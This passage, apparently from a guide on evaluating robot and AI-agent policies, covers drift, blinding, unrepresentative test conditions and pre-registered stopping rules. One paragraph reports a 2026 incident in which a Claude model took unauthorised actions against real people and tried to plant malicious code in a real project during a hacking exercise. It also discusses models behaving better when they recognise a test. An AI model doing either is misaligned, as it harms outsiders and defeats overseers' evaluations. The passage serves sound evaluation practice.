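A policy's success rate can change even if nobody retrains it. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data with robots, cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After an unrelated change to the lab, it failed all eight trials from identical starting conditions. If the success rate had stayed the same, 13 successes in 28 trials would all fall in the first 20 only about once in 500 times.

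Software can change in the same way. Bhardwaj gives a hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that routes 93% of requests correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the underlying model without notice. If the update came halfway through 109 trials, the overall rate would be about 82%, which is wrong for both versions. If the SPRT had already accepted the agent on Monday, that decision would apply only to the version that was replaced.

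Comparing early results with late ones can reveal a change this large. In Bhardwaj's scenario, the expected difference between the two halves of the test is about three standard errors. Smaller changes are easy to miss, so the tester should also record the versions of the policy, the model behind it and every tool it uses, and keep those versions fixed where the provider allows it. For a physical robot, the tester can mix in trials of a reference policy with a long track record. If both policies get worse at the same time, something in the lab has probably changed.

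Drift is especially misleading when comparing policies. If the tester runs the old policy on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, any change in the lab looks like a difference between the policies, and more trials on the same two days make the false difference look more certain. *Mulligan* avoids this by alternating the policies within a session. The operator places the objects, and every policy runs from that placement under an anonymous label. The labels are reshuffled for each new placement. This *blinding* stops the operator from favouring one policy when setting up or scoring a trial.

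### Test conditions unlike real use

Even a well-run test measures success only under its own conditions. In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues tested the same policy for cleaning up a spill on two sets of ten starting conditions. It succeeded 80% of the time with a white towel and a short blue mug, which resembled its training data, and 28% of the time with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. Each figure comes from 50 trials, and no number of trials with the familiar objects would have revealed the lower rate.

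If the tester knows how often each condition occurs in use, the test can sample conditions in the same proportions. With 80% familiar objects and 20% unfamiliar ones, the spill policy would succeed about 70% of the time. If the tester cannot reproduce some conditions, the policy's success rate under them remains unknown. For example, if the test covers 90% of use and the policy succeeds in 90% of those cases, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 81% to 91%.

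Language models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards of released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, and in one of these tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI published its own investigation that October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It found that in simulated replays Mythos 5 often continued such attacks even where it answered, when asked separately, that they would harm real people. Across 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver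 malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But newer Claude models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The investigators therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. They also advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated.

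More trials don't help if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. The measured failure rate will be about 1%, and more trials will only make that estimate more precise, although the rate in real use may be close to 10%. In separate research on whether models sabotage safety work, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell test scenarios from real usage data when prompted. Testers can build scenarios from real tasks and report how often a model's reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Monitoring after adoption then gives more direct evidence.

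### What to fix before the first trial

Each of these checks gives the tester a reason to discard results, which can bias the test. Suppose the tester reruns a quarter of all failed trials because of supposed glitches but keeps every success. A policy with p = 0.80 then appears to succeed 84% of the time, and its chance of passing the 109-trial test rises from 9.9% to about 44%.

The tester should therefore write down the following before the first trial:

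- the stopping rule, its error limits and any cap
- how to draw starting conditions and randomise their order
- what counts as a reward, and which scores to audit
- which faults make a trial invalid, judged where possible without knowing its result
- what to do if the policy, a model version or the environment changes
- which checks on the order of results to run, and what result will void the test

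The last two points must apply whatever the verdict. Suppose each test has a 9.9% chance of wrongly accepting a policy with p = 0.80. A tester who looks for problems only after a rejection, always finds one and repeats the test once will accept that policy almost 19% of the time.
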